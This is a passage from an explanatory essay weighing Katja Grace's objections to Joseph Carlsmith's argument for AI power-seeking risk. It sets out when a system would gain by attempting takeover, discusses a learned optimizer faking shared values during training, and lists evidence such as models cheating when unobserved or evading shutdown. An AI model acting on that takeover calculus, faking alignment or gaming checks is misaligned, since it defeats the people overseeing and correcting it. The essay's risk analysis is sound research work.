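A system that would get 5 out of 100 by cooperating and all 100 by taking control should try to take control if its chance of success is above 5%. A system with a modest goal, which can get 95 out of 100 by cooperating, should try only if its chance is above 95%. This is why short-term or easily satisfied goals seem safer. It also explains why good behavior in weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones will behave, since the same system with the same goal would change its behavior once its chance of success became high enough.

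Grace gives several reasons to expect p to stay low for some time. She thinks people owe their power mostly to the knowledge and cooperation of whole societies, not to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A system somewhat more capable than one person should therefore not outdo everyone. However, developers can run many copies of a system, and Grace expects AI to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

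Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They are goal-directed and more capable than any individual, and their goals differ from those of the public. Yet few people expect them to destroy humanity. Carlsmith argues that corporations consist of people, who limit what the corporations do, and this seems correct. But then, as Grace says, the argument about AI has to show that nothing similar will limit AI systems, and the five premises alone don't show that.

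### How large a gap is too large?

Grace's other objection is that the gap between what people want and what a system pursues may be small. People who warn about incomplete objectives often imagine that someone has forgotten a whole value, such as variety, when listing what people want. She compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and leaves out the nose. Networks that learn faces from photographs hardly ever make that mistake, and their errors are usually small. A system that learned human values from data might also make small errors.

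The content feed from the discussion of omitted values shows how much this could matter. Its best possible total was 20, and a proxy that ignored two of the four attributes reduced it to 14.1. If the proxy instead gives those two attributes half their correct weight, the feed settles at about 6.3, 6.3, 3.2 and 3.2, for a total of 19.0. This large error in the weights lowers the total by only 5%.

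This result depends on diminishing returns, which mean that the further the feed pushes one attribute, the more of the others it must give up for each extra unit. If it could always exchange one unit of an attribute for one unit of another, it would give up the two underweighted attributes completely, however small the error, and anyone who wanted a mix of all four would be badly off. Whether a small error is harmless therefore depends on the trade-offs a system faces.

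An important exception, according to Grace, is that a learned optimizer with its own goal might understand that it is in training and pretend to share its designers' values. Its real goal could then be almost anything. Carlsmith adds that a system may understand what people want without wanting it. An accurate picture of a face shows that a network has learned what faces look like, but it isn't evidence of what an agent would do with an accurate understanding of human values. Despite her objections, Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

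### Evidence that would change the assessment

Each premise makes some observations more likely than others. Comparing models is most informative when they come from the same developer and had similar training, because training strongly affects cheating.

| Premise | What would raise confidence | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives leave out things that matter | Experts keep finding that answers get worse as scores rise, even after developers revise the grader | Scores and expert judgment continue to agree on new kinds of task and in much longer training |
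| Systems find unwanted ways to score | Models that rarely cheat in ordinary tests cheat often when they believe nobody is checking | Models cheat equally rarely whether or not they expect a check |
| Greater capability widens what they can find | With similar training, stronger models or longer runs get past more barriers and find exploits that weaker ones missed | The number of exploits found levels off as ability and running time increase, even when researchers ask models to look for them |
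| Designers will not close the gaps in time | Failures that developers thought they had fixed return in later models, or first come to light through serious harm | Developers predict failures before release, and their fixes hold in situations they did not train on |
| With enough power, gaps become catastrophic | In contained tests, models with slightly wrong goals gather resources or evade shutdown without any prompting, across many tasks | Such models leave easy opportunities for power unused, even when power would clearly help |

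The tests in the last row can show whether a system would try to gain power, but not whether it would succeed, which also depends on the defenses it would meet. The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against this premise, because no system has yet had as much power as the premise describes.
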